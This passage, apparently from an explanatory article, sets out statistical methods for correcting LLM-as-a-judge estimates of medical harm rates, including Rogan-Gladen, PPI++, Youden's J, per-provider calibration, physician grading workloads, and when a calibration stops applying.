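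Applying the formula to these figures gives a harm rate of about 8% for the standard prompt and −37% for the cautious one. A negative rate is impossible, so the judge's specificity can't have been 55% on the answers to the cautious prompt. If the judge caught all the unsafe answers to that prompt, its specificity for that prompt must have been at least 75%. Afrasyab doesn't apply this correction and recommends treating the judge's results as evidence of a direction, not an exact rate.

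Prediction-powered inference is a more general method that doesn't need the judge's sensitivity and specificity. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains, it combines a small labeled sample with predictions for a much larger unlabeled one. For medical harm, physicians grade a random sample of answers and the judge grades all of them:

harm rate = physicians' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

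If the judge flags a larger share of answers overall than in the sample, the sample probably contains too few harmful answers, and the estimate moves up. λ determines how far it moves. With λ = 0, the judge has no influence. The original method uses λ = 1, while a later version, PPI++, uses the value that makes the estimate most precise.

The choice of λ matters when harm is rare. For the judge in the example above, the best λ is about 0.24, which lets physicians read about 18% fewer answers than they would without a judge, for the same precision. With λ = 1, they would have to read 2.6 times as many as without a judge, because its many false alarms add more noise than its correct flags remove. Both figures assume that the judge grades far more answers than the physicians do.

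### One correction for two providers

Suppose two providers' answers have the same harm rate, 4%, and one provider's model is the judge. The judge has the same specificity for both providers but misses more of the harmful answers from its own. A researcher who pools equal numbers of answers from the two providers finds a sensitivity of 65% and uses it to correct both harm rates.

| | Judge's own provider | Other provider |
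|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 55% | 75% |
| Judge's specificity | 97% | 97% |
| Rate the judge reports | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Rate after the pooled correction | 3.4% | 4.6% |
| Rate after separate corrections | 4.0% | 4.0% |

The pooled correction gets the average right but makes the comparison worse. It subtracts the same 3 points from both rates, which leaves the gap unchanged at 0.8 points. It then divides both by 0.65 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.62, which widens the gap to 1.3 points and makes the judge's own provider look even safer than in the uncorrected results. Separate corrections remove the gap because each uses the right sensitivity.

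The divisor, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to harm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that sharing one correction across models magnifies any mismatch between them by 1/J, so the resulting error is largest when the judge is poor.

Fiedler also tested this on multiple-choice exam questions, whose correct answers are known. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but Mistral Large, an outside judge, scored Gemma 12.7 points lower. A shared Rogan-Gladen correction increased that false deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. PPI++, using separately graded answers for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

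Self-preference doesn't explain this difference, because Mistral Large's provider had no model in the comparison, and its J was still 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma 4 31B, a judge from Gemma 3's family, showed the same pattern, with 0.18 and 0.53. Choosing a judge from a provider outside the test therefore removes one reason for unequal error rates, but researchers still have to check for others.

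Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference and its confidence interval, but a small difference isn't enough to justify a shared correction. On math questions, the difference in J could have been due to chance. The two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when Mistral Large was the judge. A judge can also have the same J for two providers but different error rates. For example, J is 0.70 if sensitivity is 73% and specificity is 97% for the first provider, and 75% and 95% for the second. If 4% of each provider's answers were harmful, the judge would flag 5.8% of the first provider's answers and 7.8% of the second's. Researchers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

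The medical example is invented, and real judges may show no such gap. Buckley and colleagues looked for self-preference in Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 on four clinical reasoning tasks and found no systematic pattern. But they tested scores for diagnosis and treatment decisions, so their result doesn't show whether the judges were equally sensitive to harm from each provider.

### How many grades this takes

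Physicians need to confirm about 90 harmful answers from each provider to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 55% and 75% in the judge's sensitivity at the usual 5% significance level. If 4% of answers are harmful, they would have to read about 2,200 randomly drawn answers per provider to find that many. At ten minutes each, the 4,400 answers from two providers would take one physician more than 700 hours, not counting second opinions.

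Existing studies are much smaller. The South African specialists considered 95 of their 330 diagnoses dangerous, but only 66 of the 330 came from Anthropic's models. If these were dangerous at the same rate as the rest, about 19 of them were dangerous. That is enough data to fit a shared curve but far too little to estimate sensitivity for Anthropic's models.

Physicians who have read 2,200 random answers from one provider can also estimate its harm rate directly. The table compares the precision of three estimates for the judge's own provider in the example, assuming the judge has graded many more answers than the physicians have.

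| Method | Estimate with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Physicians' grades alone | 4.0% ± 0.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 4.0% ± 1.6 points |
| PPI++ | 4.0% ± 0.7 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction gives an estimate half as precise as one from the physicians' grades alone. It discards the harm rate the physicians observed and keeps only the judge's error rates, which are uncertain. With a random sample of this size, PPI++ is the better choice, although it improves only slightly on the physicians' grades alone.

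The Rogan-Gladen formula is more useful when the graded answers aren't a random sample. Researchers can estimate sensitivity from a set with an unusually large share of harmful answers, as long as they didn't use the judge's verdicts to choose them. Afrasyab built such a set of 72 answers from questions with missing or uncertain information, including some answered under a prompt that told the model to commit to a definite answer. If this kind of selection raised the harm rate from 4% to 20%, physicians could find 90 harmful answers by reading 450 per provider instead of 2,200. But harm in deliberately difficult cases may be easier or harder to detect than ordinary harm, and the estimated sensitivity then wouldn't apply to ordinary answers.

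*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing the physicians' effort between harmful and harmless answers to make the confidence interval as short as possible. When estimating a single provider's harm rate, if harm is rare, much of the uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity, so physicians should also grade many harmless answers. They need harmful answers to test whether a judge misses more harm from its own provider.

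### When a calibration expires

A calibration is valid for one judge applying one rubric to one kind of answer. If any of the three changes, how much physicians have to redo depends on which one it is.

| What changes | What the researchers need |
|---|---|
| Judge version or prompt | The new judge's grades on the answers physicians have already graded |
| Rubric | New physician grades under the new criteria, on old or new answers |
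| Language or patient group | Physician grades on answers from the new setting |
| Model under test | Physician grades on the new model's answers |

A new judge is the easiest change to deal with. As Fiedler points out, researchers can run it on the existing graded answers and recalculate the correction without more work from physicians. The same answers can also serve as a routine check. If a judge's grades on them shift after an update, the old correction no longer applies.

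A judge's scores can differ from physicians' scores in different ways depending on the patients and cases, even if the judge and the rubric stay the same. Buckley and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 score answers about two sets of cases on the same diagnostic scale. On published teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it gave an average score of 71%, while physicians gave 88%. On real emergency department cases, it gave 82% and physicians gave 78%. A correction based on the published cases would have raised the judge's emergency scores, which were already higher than the physicians'.

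The size of the problem seems to depend on the language. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) compared GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts with those of trained annotators. On safety criteria, they agreed on 96.4% of items in English and 95.2% in Chinese. Rouillard and colleagues cite a study from Rwanda in which judges performed significantly worse on text in Kinyarwanda and missed demographic biases that local doctors identified. Raw agreement can be high even when a judge misses harm, so the small difference between English and Chinese doesn't show that the same correction works for both.

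The change researchers are most likely to overlook is a new model under test, because the judge and the questions stay the same. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* checked its judge only on answers from GLM-5 and warns that this doesn't validate the judge for every model. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) compared a judge with clinicians on 12 versions of two models, and agreement ranged from 82.5% to 97.5%. The clinicians reviewed only 40 answers per version, so chance alone could produce a range about that wide. Fiedler's biology results are stronger evidence that a judge's accuracy can depend on the model it grades.
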